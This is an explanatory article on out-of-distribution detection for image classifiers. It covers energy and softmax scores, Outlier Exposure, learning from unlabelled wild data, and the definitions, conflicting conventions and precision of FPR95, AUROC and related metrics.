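# Learning out-of-distribution detectors from unlabelled wild data, and measuring their false positive rates

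## What is an out-of-distribution detector, and what is wild data?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that a trained classifier should not classify. An image classifier is trained on labelled pictures from a fixed list of classes, and it assigns every picture it receives to one of those classes, even if the picture shows none of them. A classifier for ten kinds of animal and vehicle has no output for a house number or a cathedral, so it labels them "truck" or "frog", often with high confidence. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025) describes an object detector, trained on driving images, that confidently labelled a helicopter as one of its known objects.

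An input is *in-distribution* (ID) when it comes from the distribution that produced the classifier's labelled training data, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when it comes from a different one. In most image experiments, the OOD inputs are pictures of classes the classifier doesn't have. The terms are relative to a classifier, so a photograph of a pickup truck is OOD for a classifier without a pickup truck class but may be ID for one that has it. A system that has to label the known classes and reject everything else uses a detector to decide whether each input is ID. If it is, the classifier picks the class. If it isn't, the system can decline to answer or pass the picture to a person.

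### A score and a threshold

A typical detector consists of a score function, which maps each input to a single number, and a threshold on that number. Engineers usually set the threshold using ID data alone, so that the detector accepts a high share of it, typically 95 percent. This share is called the recall, or true positive rate, with ID as the positive class. Setting the threshold this way is convenient because it requires no OOD examples, but it therefore doesn't show how many OOD inputs the detector will accept. The share of OOD inputs accepted at 95 percent recall is called the FPR95, and it is the standard error rate in this field.

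The simplest scores use the classifier's outputs directly. For each class, the network computes a real number called a logit, and a larger logit means stronger support for that class. For example, a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and truck, might give an input the logits 6, 2 and 1.

*Maximum softmax probability* is the older score. The softmax function exponentiates the logits, which gives 403.4, 7.4 and 2.7, and divides each by their sum, 413.5. This produces probabilities of 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007, and the score is the largest, 0.976. A low score suggests an OOD input. The score is still in common use, though *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) lists overconfidence as its known weakness.

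The *energy score* starts from the same exponentials but keeps their sum:

E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x))

Here fᵢ(x) is the logit of class i. For the invented input, the energy is −log 413.5, or −6.02. Energy tends to be lower for inputs that resemble the training data, so the detector flags inputs with high energy. Many authors negate the energy so that a higher number means "more ID-like", which doesn't change how inputs rank from most to least ID-like.

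Subtracting 4 from every logit leaves 2, −2 and −3. The softmax probabilities do not change, because the subtraction cancels out of the ratio, so the maximum is still 0.976. The energy, however, rises from −6.02 to −2.02. Two inputs can therefore have the same maximum softmax probability but quite different energies. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020), which proposed energy as a detection score for ordinary classifiers, shows a similar effect with real images. Its network gave one familiar image a maximum softmax probability of 1.0 and an image of a house number 0.99, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

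The log of the maximum softmax probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. (In the example, −6.02 + 6 = −0.02, which is the log of 0.976.) ID inputs tend to have a low energy and a high largest logit, so the two terms partly offset each other in the softmax score, and some of the information is lost.

Liu and colleagues also argue that ordinary training lowers the energy of ID inputs, so that energy follows the density of the training data. Their argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because the usual training loss, cross-entropy, depends on the logits only through the softmax. Adding the same constant to all of an input's logits changes its energy but not the loss, so the loss alone doesn't determine the energy of a given input. Whether the level of the energy is informative therefore has to be tested, and the evidence is good but not uniform. With a ten-class classifier and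 six sources of outliers, the average FPR95 fell from 51 percent with maximum softmax to 33 percent with energy. On two of the six sources, however, energy had a slightly lower AUROC, which is the probability that a random ID input gets a more ID-like score than a random OOD input.

### Outlier Exposure and its assumption

Both scores belong to *ID-only methods*, which use no outliers in training. An obvious next step is to show the network some. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, take a classifier, add an auxiliary set of pictures that they treat as outliers, and train the network to be unconfident on them. *Outlier Exposure* (OE) minimises

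average over ID images of [−log p_y(x)] + λ · average over auxiliary images of [H(U; p(x))]

where p(x) is the vector of softmax probabilities, y is the correct class, and λ sets the weight of the second term (0.5 in the image experiments). H(U; p) is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution over the k classes to the network's prediction, that is, the average of −log p over all classes. It is smallest when every class gets probability 1/k. If the invented input above were an auxiliary image, its second term would be 3.02, against a minimum of log 3, or 1.10, and training would flatten the prediction towards one third for each class.

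Across eight sources of test outliers, some natural and some synthetic, the method raised the average AUROC of the maximum softmax score from 89.3 to 97.8 percent for a ten-class classifier and from 73.1 to 87.9 percent for a hundred-class one. Liu and colleagues use auxiliary outliers in a similar way, but their loss acts on the energy instead. It penalises ID images whose energy is above one margin and auxiliary images whose energy is below another.

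Both versions assume that the auxiliary set contains no ID images. Suppose it includes a photograph of a dog, and "dog" is one of the classifier's classes. The first term of the loss trains the network to label such pictures "dog" with confidence, while the second trains it to spread its probability evenly over all the classes. These aims conflict, and the more such images the set contains, the smaller the share of the second term that comes from outliers.

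Keeping the set clean takes work. Hendrycks and colleagues drew their auxiliary images from a very large collection scraped from the web, and removed every example that also appears in their ID datasets. A program can remove copies, but finding new pictures of familiar classes requires a person or another model to judge what each picture shows. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022) object to this labour in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, which introduced WOODS, a method for training on deployment data. They also tested what happens without it. With a hundred-class classifier, the FPR95 of OE was 44 percent when all the auxiliary images were outliers and 75 percent when only one in twenty was. Contamination explains only part of the difference, because the batches had a fixed size and the dirtier ones also held fewer outliers to learn from. But a deployed system would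 face both problems at once.

Their other objection is that outliers gathered offline may differ from those encountered in use. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues found that auxiliary and test outliers need not be similar: a house-number classifier trained with only natural photographs as outliers became better at rejecting emojis and photographed letters. But it seemed to matter that the auxiliary set was realistic and varied. Training on ID images with random noise added generalised poorly to other outliers, and a large set with only ten classes hardly helped a hundred-class classifier.

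OE is weakest on *near OOD* inputs, which closely resemble the ID data. When the test outliers for the hundred-class classifier came from a sister dataset with similar subjects, OE raised the AUROC only from 75.4 to 75.7 percent. With the two datasets swapped, it raised the AUROC from 87.9 to 93.3 percent. A broad offline collection can therefore be enough when the outliers look nothing like the ID data, but it is less dependable when they resemble it. Someone who collects the set in advance may not know which case will apply.

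### Wild data

*Wild data* is a sample of the unlabelled images that a classifier receives in use. Some are ID and some are OOD, with no record of which is which. The sample is easy to gather because nobody has to annotate it, and it is more likely than an offline set to contain the kinds of outlier the classifier encounters in use. Its drawback is that it also contains ID images, often as the majority, which OE excludes from its outlier set.

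Katz-Samuels and colleagues describe the stream with the Huber contamination model, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964 to study data with a share of foreign observations in it:

P_wild = (1 − π) P_in + π P_out

P_in is the distribution of ID inputs, P_out is the distribution of the outliers in the stream, and π, the *mixing fraction*, is the share of OOD inputs. In this model, each wild image comes from P_out with probability π and from P_in otherwise. If π is 0.1, then 10,000 wild images contain about 1,000 outliers and 9,000 images that the classifier ought to accept. The model requires π to be greater than zero, since a detector can't learn about outliers from a stream that contains none.

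The formula also shows why OE has trouble with wild data. If wild data replaces the clean auxiliary set, the second term of the OE loss splits into two parts, one over outliers with weight π and one over ID images with weight 1 − π. This term trains the model to make unconfident predictions, and at π = 0.1, nine tenths of its weight is on ID images, for which the predictions should be confident.

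The training algorithm receives a set of labelled ID images and the unlabelled mixture. As Du, Fang and colleagues (2024) stress in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, it does not receive labels showing which wild images are ID and which are OOD. It does not receive π either. An algorithm that flagged the most unusual tenth of the wild data would be relying on a value of π that nobody would have in practice.

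In published experiments, researchers make the wild mixture themselves, so they know both the proportion of outliers, π, and which images are outliers. Katz-Samuels and colleagues split the 50,000 training images of an ID dataset in half, keep one half as labelled data, and remove the labels from the other half to form the ID part of the wild data. They then add images from an outlier dataset at a chosen π between 0.05 and 1. Their main training procedure follows the rules above, but they used known outliers for validation, to choose each method's settings, and a real deployment would not have such a set ready. They also describe a way to validate with only ID data and the mixture.

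### Which outliers, and which kind of shift

The P_out in the formula is the distribution of outliers in the wild training data. The outliers at test time may or may not follow the same distribution, and whether they do greatly affects how a result should be interpreted.

In the *seen-outlier setting*, the test outliers come from the same source as the outliers in the wild data. A detector might train on a mixture of ID images and house numbers, then be tested on different images from the same collection of house numbers. This setting fits a deployment in which the same kinds of stray input keep arriving. Katz-Samuels and colleagues call it "stationary", and they build a separate mixture and train a separate detector for each outlier dataset. In the *unseen-outlier setting*, which they call "non-stationary", the test outliers come from a source that contributed nothing to the wild data. The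 training outliers might be random web pictures and the test outliers house numbers. This setting is the harder test, and it fits a deployment in which new kinds of stray input appear.

An input can also differ from the training data in more than one way. *Semantic shift* is a change of class, where no label on the classifier's list is correct for the picture. Du and colleagues define OOD data in this sense, as inputs from unknown classes. *Covariate shift* is a change of appearance with the class unchanged. A dog photographed in fog, or a drawing of a dog, may look like nothing in the training set, but "dog" is still the correct label. A detector that rejects the foggy dog has detected a real difference, but it has also discarded a picture that the classifier might have labelled correctly. The Huber mixture has no separate component for such images, because it models every ID image in the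 stream as coming from the same distribution as the training data.

### The image datasets

The experiments on wild data use a few public datasets. Usually, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 supply the ID images and the other datasets supply the outliers. Most of the descriptions below follow Hendrycks and colleagues.

- **CIFAR-10**: colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes of animals and vehicles, with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images.
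- **CIFAR-100**: photographs of the same size and number in 100 classes, none of them shared with CIFAR-10 although some are close (CIFAR-10 has trucks, CIFAR-100 has pickup trucks).
- **SVHN**: 32 by 32 colour images of house numbers, in ten classes for the digits 0 to 9.
- **Textures**: images of surfaces and patterns that people can describe in a word, such as "striped".
- **Places365**: photographs of scenes, such as rooms and landscapes, in 365 categories.
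- **LSUN-Crop**: small patches cut out of the pictures in LSUN, another collection of scenes with fewer categories than Places365.
- **LSUN-Resize**: whole LSUN pictures shrunk to the size of a CIFAR image.
- **300K Random Images**: a subset of 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection that served as the auxiliary set for OE; Katz-Samuels and colleagues, in their conference slides, describe the subset as cleaned.

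## What does the false positive rate at 95 percent recall measure?

A detector can make two kinds of error, accepting an OOD input or rejecting an ID input. FPR95 measures how often it accepts OOD inputs when the threshold is set so that it rejects 5 percent of ID inputs.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues treat ID as the positive class, so "positive" means "accepted as ID". The TPR, or recall, is the share of ID inputs that the detector accepts, and the FPR is the share of OOD inputs that it accepts. Ordinarily, a false positive is a false alarm, which here would be a rejected ID input. Under this convention, a rejected ID input is a false negative, and the rate of such errors is 1 − TPR. Katz-Samuels and colleagues also report ID accuracy, the share of ID test images that the classifier labels correctly. Training for detection can lower this accuracy, which neither TPR nor FPR measures.

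### A worked example

Suppose a detector gives these invented scores to 20 ID images and 20 OOD images. A higher score means "more ID-like", and the detector accepts every image that scores at or above its threshold.

- **ID:** 98, 96, 95, 93, 91, 90, 88, 86, 85, 83, 81, 80, 78, 76, 74, 71, 68, 64, 59, 22
- **OOD:** 79, 77, 61, 52, 47, 44, 41, 38, 35, 33, 30, 28, 25, 21, 18, 15, 12, 9, 6, 3

The detector has to accept 19 of the 20 ID images to reach 95 percent recall. The highest threshold that accepts 19 of them is 59. Three OOD images score at least 59 (79, 77 and 61), so FPR95 is 3/20, or 15 percent.

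Other thresholds give other pairs of rates:

| Threshold | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60% | 0% |
| 78 | 65% | 5% |
| 64 | 90% | 10% |
| 59 | 95% | 15% |
| 22 | 100% | 65% |

The *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve* plots TPR against FPR for every threshold. FPR95 is the FPR at the point on the curve where TPR is 95 percent. A target of 100 percent would be a poor choice, as the last row of the table shows, because accepting one odd ID image with a score of 22 also means accepting ten more outliers.

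AUROC is the area under the whole curve. It equals the fraction of all possible pairs of one ID image and one OOD image in which the ID image scores higher, with ties counting one half. The example has 20 × 20 = 400 pairs, and the ID image scores higher in 373 of them, so AUROC is 93.25 percent. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50 percent.

Both numbers come from the ROC curve, so they depend only on the order of the scores, and doubling every score changes neither. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) points out that the best score for such metrics is the likelihood ratio, which compares an input's probability under the ID and OOD distributions. A detector that computed this ratio exactly would therefore come first on both FPR95 and AUROC. Real detectors only approximate it, and they can do so well in one part of the curve and badly in another.

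### The same name for a different error

In their Outlier Exposure paper, Hendrycks and colleagues treat out-of-distribution images as the positive class. Their FPR95 is the probability that the detector wrongly flags an in-distribution image when it catches 95 percent of the outliers. To catch 19 of the 20 outliers in the example, the detector has to reject every image that scores 77 or less. That includes seven in-distribution images, so FPR95 is 35 percent under this definition, compared with 15 percent under the previous one for the same detector and images.

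The two definitions use different points on the same curve. With ID as positive, the reported figure is the FPR at the point where TPR is 95 percent. The OE paper's figure is 1 − TPR at the point where FPR is 5 percent. Neither figure can be converted into the other without the curve. AUROC is the same under both definitions, because reversing both the labels and the order of the scores doesn't change which pairs of ID and OOD examples are ranked correctly.

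Hendrycks and colleagues report that OE lowered the average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 62.7 to 38.5 percent, where FPR95 is the share of ID images rejected. Katz-Samuels and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 18.89 percent for OE with the same ID dataset, but they measure the share of outliers accepted. The experiments also differ in their training data and test outliers, but the two percentages would not be comparable even if everything else matched.

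Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found papers on both sides of this split, and some that never state which class is positive. They note that the FPR95 in OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, is a different metric from the FPR95 in the paper on ViM, a well-known detector. Later papers have not settled the matter:

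- *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) takes ID as positive and writes out the formulas, which leaves no doubt.
- *What Information Matters?* (2026), on graph data, describes FPR95 as the rate at which ID samples are misclassified as OOD.
- *GOLD* (2025), also on graphs, gives both meanings in one paragraph.
- *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, calls OOD the positive class but sets the threshold where 95 percent of the ID data is correctly classified.

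Katz-Samuels and colleagues treat in-distribution examples as the positive class in their main results, as do Du and colleagues, so FPR95 means the same thing in both papers' tables. In an appendix, however, Katz-Samuels and colleagues treat outliers as the positive class and call the same error "FNR@95".

### How many of the alarms are right?

TPR and FPR each describe one class, so neither depends on how common outliers are. But a detector's operator sees a mixture of both classes, and the mixing fraction π matters a great deal in that setting.

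Katz-Samuels and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 7.8 percent on CIFAR-100 for WOODS-alt, a variant of WOODS that detects outliers with a small added network. At that rate, if 10,000 inputs include 1,000 outliers (π = 0.1), the detector catches 922 outliers and passes 78. It also rejects 5 percent of the 9,000 ID inputs, or 450. Of its 1,372 flags, 67 percent are therefore correct.

With π = 0.01 there are only 100 outliers. The detector catches about 92 of them, but it also rejects 495 of the 9,900 ID inputs. Now only about 16 percent of the flags are right, and a person who checks them will find that five out of six concern ordinary pictures. In general, with F for FPR95, the share of correct flags is

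π(1 − F) / [π(1 − F) + 0.05(1 − π)]

Lowering F hardly makes the flags more reliable. Even a detector with F = 0 would reject 5 percent of ID inputs at this threshold, and its flags would be right 69 percent of the time at π = 0.1 and 17 percent at π = 0.01. Lowering F does reduce the number of missed outliers, from 78 to none when F = 0. An operator who wants more reliable flags has to accept more ID inputs, say 99 percent. That would cut the false alarms at π = 0.01 from 495 to 99, but more outliers would pass, and FPR95 doesn't measure how many.

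Overall accuracy is a poor guide too. At π = 0.01, a system that accepts everything makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 inputs, and the detector above makes about 503. The detector may still be worth using if a missed outlier does far more harm than a needless check. Some papers, such as *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability*, report *detection error*, the lowest error rate over all thresholds, assuming that ID and OOD inputs are equally common. The threshold that gives this lowest error can be far from the best one for a stream in which outliers are rare.

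AUPR takes the base rate into account. It is the area under the curve of *precision* against the share of outliers caught, where precision is the share of flags that are right if OOD is the positive class. *What Information Matters?* recommends AUPR for rare outliers, where a high AUROC can give too favourable an impression. For example, in tests by Hendrycks and colleagues with one outlier for every five ID images, OE's average AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 87.9 percent, but its AUPR was only 58.2 percent. Guessing would give an AUPR of about 17 percent.

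The drawback is that AUPR changes with the composition of the test set. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), a survey, reports it separately for each share of outliers for this reason. AUPR also depends on which class is treated as positive, and *OpenMIBOOD* computes it both ways and takes the harmonic mean.

### When FPR95 and AUROC disagree

The same two detectors can come out in a different order on FPR95 and AUROC. Katz-Samuels and colleagues compared WOODS, which detects outliers by their energy, with WOODS-alt, using Places365 as the source of outliers:

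| ID dataset | Method | FPR95 (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | WOODS | 37.90 | **91.22** |
| CIFAR-100 | WOODS-alt | **29.58** | 90.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | WOODS | 12.49 | **97.00** |
| CIFAR-10 | WOODS-alt | **11.51** | 96.25 |

On CIFAR-100, WOODS-alt lets through about eight fewer outliers in every hundred, yet its AUROC is lower. The AUROC gap of 0.62 points is about one and a half times its standard error over the five training runs, so the methods could be tied on AUROC rather than ranked in the opposite order. The evidence for a reversal is stronger on CIFAR-10, where both gaps are small but each is more than twice its standard error.

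Such reversals happen when two ROC curves cross. WOODS-alt has the lower false positive rate at 95 percent recall, so WOODS must do better at other recall levels to have the larger area under its curve. The two measures constrain each other only loosely. If FPR95 is F, recall is at most 95 percent at false positive rates below F and at least 95 percent at rates above it. AUROC must therefore lie between 0.95(1 − F) and 1 − 0.05F. WOODS-alt's FPR95 of 29.58 percent is compatible with any AUROC from 66.9 to 98.5 percent.

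Du and colleagues report a more extreme pair for CIFAR-100 with Textures as the outliers. Both methods are ID-only. CSI has an FPR95 of 74.70 percent and an AUROC of 92.66, while KNN+ has an FPR95 of 46.26 percent and an AUROC of 87.40. CSI's results are possible together, but only if recall averages at least 90 percent over the first three quarters of the curve and climbs very slowly to 95. This could happen if a few percent of ID images had very low scores. An error in the table could also explain the figures, since CSI's results on the other outlier sets look less odd.

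*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents trained by reinforcement learning, argues that AUROC alone is not enough to choose a detector, because a deployed detector works at a single threshold. In its tests, the same few detectors did best on AUROC, FPR95 and detection delay when the anomalies were simple, but the three metrics gave different results on harder anomalies. Its FPR95 treats anomalies as the positive class. The argument supports using FPR95 if the operator will accept 95 percent of ID inputs. An operator who plans to accept 99 percent needs the FPR at 99 percent, and a lower FPR for WOODS-alt at 95 percent does not guarantee a lower one at 99.

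### How precise is a published FPR95?

FPR95 is estimated from a finite number of images. If the threshold were known exactly, the number of accepted outliers would follow a binomial distribution, and the standard error of FPR95 would be √(F(1 − F)/N), where F is the false positive rate and N is the number of test outliers.

Katz-Samuels et al. and Du et al. both keep 30 percent of the 5,640 Textures images for testing, or about 1,690. For SVHN, Du et al. use the dataset's own test set of 26,032 images.

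The threshold is an estimate as well, because it comes from the scores of a sample of ID images. With 10,000 of them, the size of the CIFAR test sets, the true recall at the estimated threshold has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05/10,000), or 0.22 percentage points. The effect on FPR95 depends on r, the number of points by which FPR rises for each extra point of recall near the threshold. Combining both sources gives

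standard error² ≈ F(1 − F)/N_out + r² × 0.95 × 0.05/N_in

where N_out and N_in are the numbers of OOD and ID test images. The value of r depends on the detector. If ID and OOD scores follow bell curves of equal width, r is about 1.7 when F is 10 percent and 3.7 when F is 40 percent. With those values, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| FPR95 | Test outliers | From the outliers | From the threshold | Combined |
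|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Textures, about 1,690 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| 10% | SVHN, 26,032 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| 40% | Textures, about 1,690 | 1.19 | 0.82 | 1.44 |
| 40% | SVHN, 26,032 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

A 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors each way, so an FPR95 of 10 percent on Textures has an interval from 8.4 to 11.6 percent. SVHN has fifteen times as many outliers, but its interval is half as wide rather than a quarter, because the ID test set is the same size and most of the remaining error comes from the threshold.

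The approximation fails for very low rates. At an FPR95 of 0.1 percent, a detector would accept about 26 outliers from SVHN and fewer than two from Textures, so a single image would change the Textures result by more than half its value.

Published margins usually don't measure sampling error. Katz-Samuels and colleagues, for example, report standard errors over five runs with different random seeds. For WOODS-alt on CIFAR-100 and Textures, they give 9.12 ± 0.3, while the sampling error at that level is nearly 0.8. If every run uses the same test images, adding runs will reduce the reported margin but not the sampling error. Comparisons between methods are somewhat more reliable than single figures, because two detectors tested on the same images tend to misclassify the same ones, so their sampling errors partly cancel.

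### Setting the threshold on other data

If researchers choose the threshold from the ID test scores, recall on the test set is 95 percent by construction. An operator has to set the threshold before the inputs arrive, using a separate validation set of ID images, so recall on new ID images will only be close to 95 percent.

With 1,000 validation images, the standard error of the recall is 0.69 points. Under the same bell-curve assumption, an error of that size shifts the FPR by about 1.2 points when the FPR is 10 percent and 2.6 points when it is 40 percent. A report that uses a validation threshold therefore has to give both recall and FPR to be fair. In the worked example, a validation set might give a threshold of 64 where the test set would give 59. The FPR would fall from 15 to 10 percent, which looks like progress, but recall would also fall, from 95 to 90 percent. Choosing the threshold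 on the classifier's training images is riskier still. A network tends to give higher confidence scores to images it was trained on, so the threshold may be too strict and the detector may reject more than 5 percent of new ID images.

Another option is to choose the threshold using some known outliers. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tried this on two detectors for CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the validation outliers. One of them, ODIN, adjusts the softmax score of an ordinary network. With a threshold that accepts 95 percent of ID images, ODIN missed 4.30 percent of the outliers from Tiny ImageNet, a set of object photographs, and 50.92 percent of those from SVHN. With the threshold chosen using the validation outliers, it missed only 0.46 and 17.00 percent, but it rejected 19.56 percent of ID images. The validation outliers closely resembled the ID data, so a threshold strict enough to catch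 them also rejects many ID images.

Their main complaint about benchmarks is that researchers often fit a separate threshold to each outlier dataset, although a real system must use one threshold for all inputs. This applies to the OOD-positive FPR95, whose threshold comes from the outlier scores. The ID-positive version avoids this problem as long as there is only one detector. But Katz-Samuels and colleagues used a separate detector for each source in their seen-outlier results, so each column of their main table has its own threshold. An average over those columns therefore summarises five specialised systems rather than one system that handles all five sources.

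### Proposed replacements

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also object that AUROC, AUPR and FPR95 measure how much the ID and OOD scores overlap, but not how far apart they are. Suppose a detector scores all ID images below 0.50 and all outliers above 0.51. Its AUROC is 100 percent, but a threshold of 0.45 or 0.55 might cause many errors. A second detector that scores ID images near 0 and outliers near 1 has the same AUROC and works at almost any threshold.

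Their alternative is the *Area Under the Threshold Curve* (AUTC), which requires scores between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning more OOD-like. For every threshold, one computes the share of ID images flagged and the share of outliers missed. Plotting each share against the threshold gives two curves, and the AUTC is the average of the areas under them. A perfect detector, which scores every ID image 0 and every outlier 1, has an AUTC of 0, and a random one has an AUTC of 0.5.

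The definition reduces to something simpler. An ID image with score s is flagged at every threshold below s, so it contributes s to its area. An outlier with score s is missed at every threshold above s and contributes 1 − s. Therefore

AUTC = ½ (1 + mean ID score − mean OOD score)

AUTC thus measures the gap between two averages, so its main weakness is that it depends on how the scores are scaled. If every ID image scores 0.4 and every outlier 0.6, AUTC is 0.4. Stretching the scores to 0.01 and 0.99 lowers it to 0.01, although the detector can make exactly the same decisions as before. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity. They also point out that AUTC weights both kinds of error equally and favours extreme scores over scores that express the probability of being OOD. Energy has no fixed range, so using AUTC would require choosing how to map it to values between 0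 and 1, and that choice would affect the ranking.

The paper's own experiment gives AUTC mixed support. On Tiny ImageNet, the other detector, SNGP, had a better AUTC than ODIN (26.42 percent against 33.57, where lower is better). Yet ODIN had the higher AUROC (99.11 against 97.38) and missed fewer outliers when 95 percent of ID images were accepted (4.30 percent against 14.11). SNGP's miss rate also changed more when the threshold moved to the one chosen on CIFAR-100, an instability that a low AUTC should rule out. For each detector, however, the outlier sets with the highest AUTC showed the largest changes in miss rate. The paper leaves open whether better separation leads to more robust detection.

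AUTC has seen some use outside the main benchmarks. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a paper on arc welding, presents it alongside the older metrics and says that FPR95 relies on "one arbitrary threshold". *STOOD-X methodology* (2025) says that AUROC remains the standard metric on the OpenOOD leaderboard. It defends AUROC as a summary over all thresholds and FPR95 as a check on behaviour at high recall.

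Both metrics are worth keeping because they don't depend on the scale of the scores, so they can be used to compare a detector that outputs energies with one that outputs probabilities. FPR95 also translates directly into a number of missed outliers. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues want AUTC to accompany a fixed-threshold metric, not replace it. Their most useful advice for reporting FPR95 is to use one threshold for all outlier datasets, choose it without the test outliers, and give the rate of each kind of error.

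## How can unlabelled data teach a detector what is out of distribution?

Measuring a detector's false positive rate (FPR) directly requires images labelled as out of distribution, and wild data has no labels. A detector can still learn from wild data, because the share of wild images it accepts depends on its FPR.

### The mixture identity

Take a detector with a fixed threshold and a stream with mixing fraction π. Weighting TPR and FPR by the shares of ID and OOD images in the stream gives A, the share of all wild images that the detector accepts:

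A = (1 − π) · TPR + π · FPR

Suppose TPR is 95 percent, π is 0.1 and FPR is 8 percent. Of 10,000 wild images, 9,000 are ID and the detector accepts 8,550 of them. The other 1,000 are OOD and it accepts 80. A is then 8,630 out of 10,000, or 86.3 percent.

An operator can find A by counting and TPR by testing the detector on labelled ID images. The operator doesn't know π, but it is a property of the stream, so it is the same for every detector. If two detectors both accept 95 percent of ID images, the first term of the formula is the same for both, so the one that accepts fewer wild images has the lower FPR. A training algorithm can therefore lower FPR by holding TPR at 95 percent and reducing the number of wild images that the detector accepts. This requires neither labels for the wild images nor the value of π.

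Without the condition on recall, rejecting everything would minimize A. The condition keeps A from falling below (1 − π) · TPR, which is 85.5 percent in the example, and A reaches that level only when FPR is zero.

### Why a small π makes learning hard

Solving the identity for FPR gives

FPR = [A − (1 − π) · TPR] / π

Dividing by π magnifies errors in A and TPR. At π = 0.1, an operator who measures A as 87.3 percent instead of 86.3 will calculate an FPR of 18 percent instead of 8. A one-point error in TPR moves the FPR by (1 − π)/π points, which is nine here. At π = 0.01, a one-point error in A moves the FPR by 100 points, and a one-point error in TPR moves it by 99.

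Sampling alone can produce errors of this size. The table shows the standard error of the calculated FPR, in percentage points, when the true FPR is 8 percent. It assumes that the operator knows π and measures A and TPR on 10,000 fresh images each.

| π | Share accepted (A) | Error from A | Error from TPR | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51.5% | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 86.3% | 3.4 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
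| 0.05 | 90.7% | 5.8 | 4.1 | 7.1 |
| 0.01 | 94.1% | 23.5 | 21.6 | 31.9 |

When only one image in a hundred is an outlier (π = 0.01), the calculation is useless at this sample size. Comparing two detectors on the same images is easier because some of the sampling error cancels, but the difference is also small, since a detector whose FPR is ten percentage points lower accepts only ten fewer images in 10,000.

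### Telling ID data from the mixture

Blanchard, Lee and Scott developed the theory behind this approach in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (2010). They count an ID input as a false positive when the detector flags it, so their false negative rate is what Katz-Samuels and colleagues call the FPR.

They propose training a binary classifier to distinguish the labelled ID sample from the wild sample, treating every wild input as an outlier, while limiting the share of ID inputs it may reject. When π is small, most of those outlier labels are wrong. Even so, the best rule for separating ID inputs from wild ones under this limit is also the best rule for separating ID inputs from true outliers.

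The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics. Among all rules that reject at most a given share of ID inputs, the one that catches the most outliers applies a threshold to the likelihood ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x), where p_out and p_in are the densities of the OOD and ID distributions. For the mixture, the ratio is

p_wild(x)/p_in(x) = (1 − π) + π · p_out(x)/p_in(x)

As long as π is above zero, the left side rises whenever p_out(x)/p_in(x) rises. Both ratios therefore rank all inputs in the same order. A threshold set to reject 5 percent of ID inputs rejects the same inputs under either ratio, so the learner doesn't need to know π.

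The formula also shows that when π is small, near-OOD inputs become hard to detect, while outliers that look nothing like ID data can remain easy to find. Suppose one image is five times as likely under the OOD distribution as under the ID distribution, and another is one fifth as likely. At π = 0.1, their mixture ratios are 1.4 and 0.92. At π = 0.01, they are 1.04 and 0.992, and a learner needs a lot of data to tell them apart. An image that is a thousand times as likely under the OOD distribution has a ratio of about 11 even at π = 0.01.

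An ID-only method that rejects inputs where p_in is low is effectively thresholding 1/p_in(x). Blanchard and colleagues point out that this is optimal only if outliers are spread evenly over the region where ID inputs occur, which is rarely a reasonable assumption. Wild data can reveal outliers even where ID images are common. A single blurry grey picture may look ordinary, but if such pictures make up 2 percent of the labelled data and 6 percent of the wild data, outliers must account for the surplus, provided that the ID part of the wild data has the same distribution as the labelled data.

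### Guarantees with finite data

A trained detector only approximates the best rule. Suppose its accepted share of wild inputs is d above the lowest achievable value, and it rejects ε more of the ID inputs than the limit allows. Blanchard and colleagues prove that its FPR is then at most

[d + (1 − π)ε] / π

above the lowest achievable FPR. With π = 0.1, d of half a point and ε of one point, the FPR could be 14 points too high. The proof assumes that the available set of rules is rich enough for the best rule to use the whole allowance of rejected ID inputs.

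They also bound the error that comes from limited data. Let the learner choose from a set of rules with VC dimension V, a measure of how flexible the set is, and give it m labelled ID inputs and n wild inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the FPR of the rule it chooses exceeds that of the best rule in the set by at most

(c/π)(ε_m + ε_n), where ε_k = √[(V log k − log δ)/k]

and c is a constant. The bound shrinks to zero as both samples grow, whatever the distribution of the outliers. It contains a separate term for each sample, so collecting more wild images can't make up for a small labelled set. If π falls by a factor of ten, keeping the same guarantee takes roughly a hundred times as much data. In a preprint of the paper, Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2009), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection*, remark that nobody can avoid this difficulty.

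The guarantee supports the principle but doesn't predict the error of a real detector. Blanchard and colleagues say that such bounds tend to be too loose to use and that finding the rule their theorem describes is computationally infeasible. Katz-Samuels and colleagues later extended the result to a loss that a neural network can minimise, and the factor 1/π remained.

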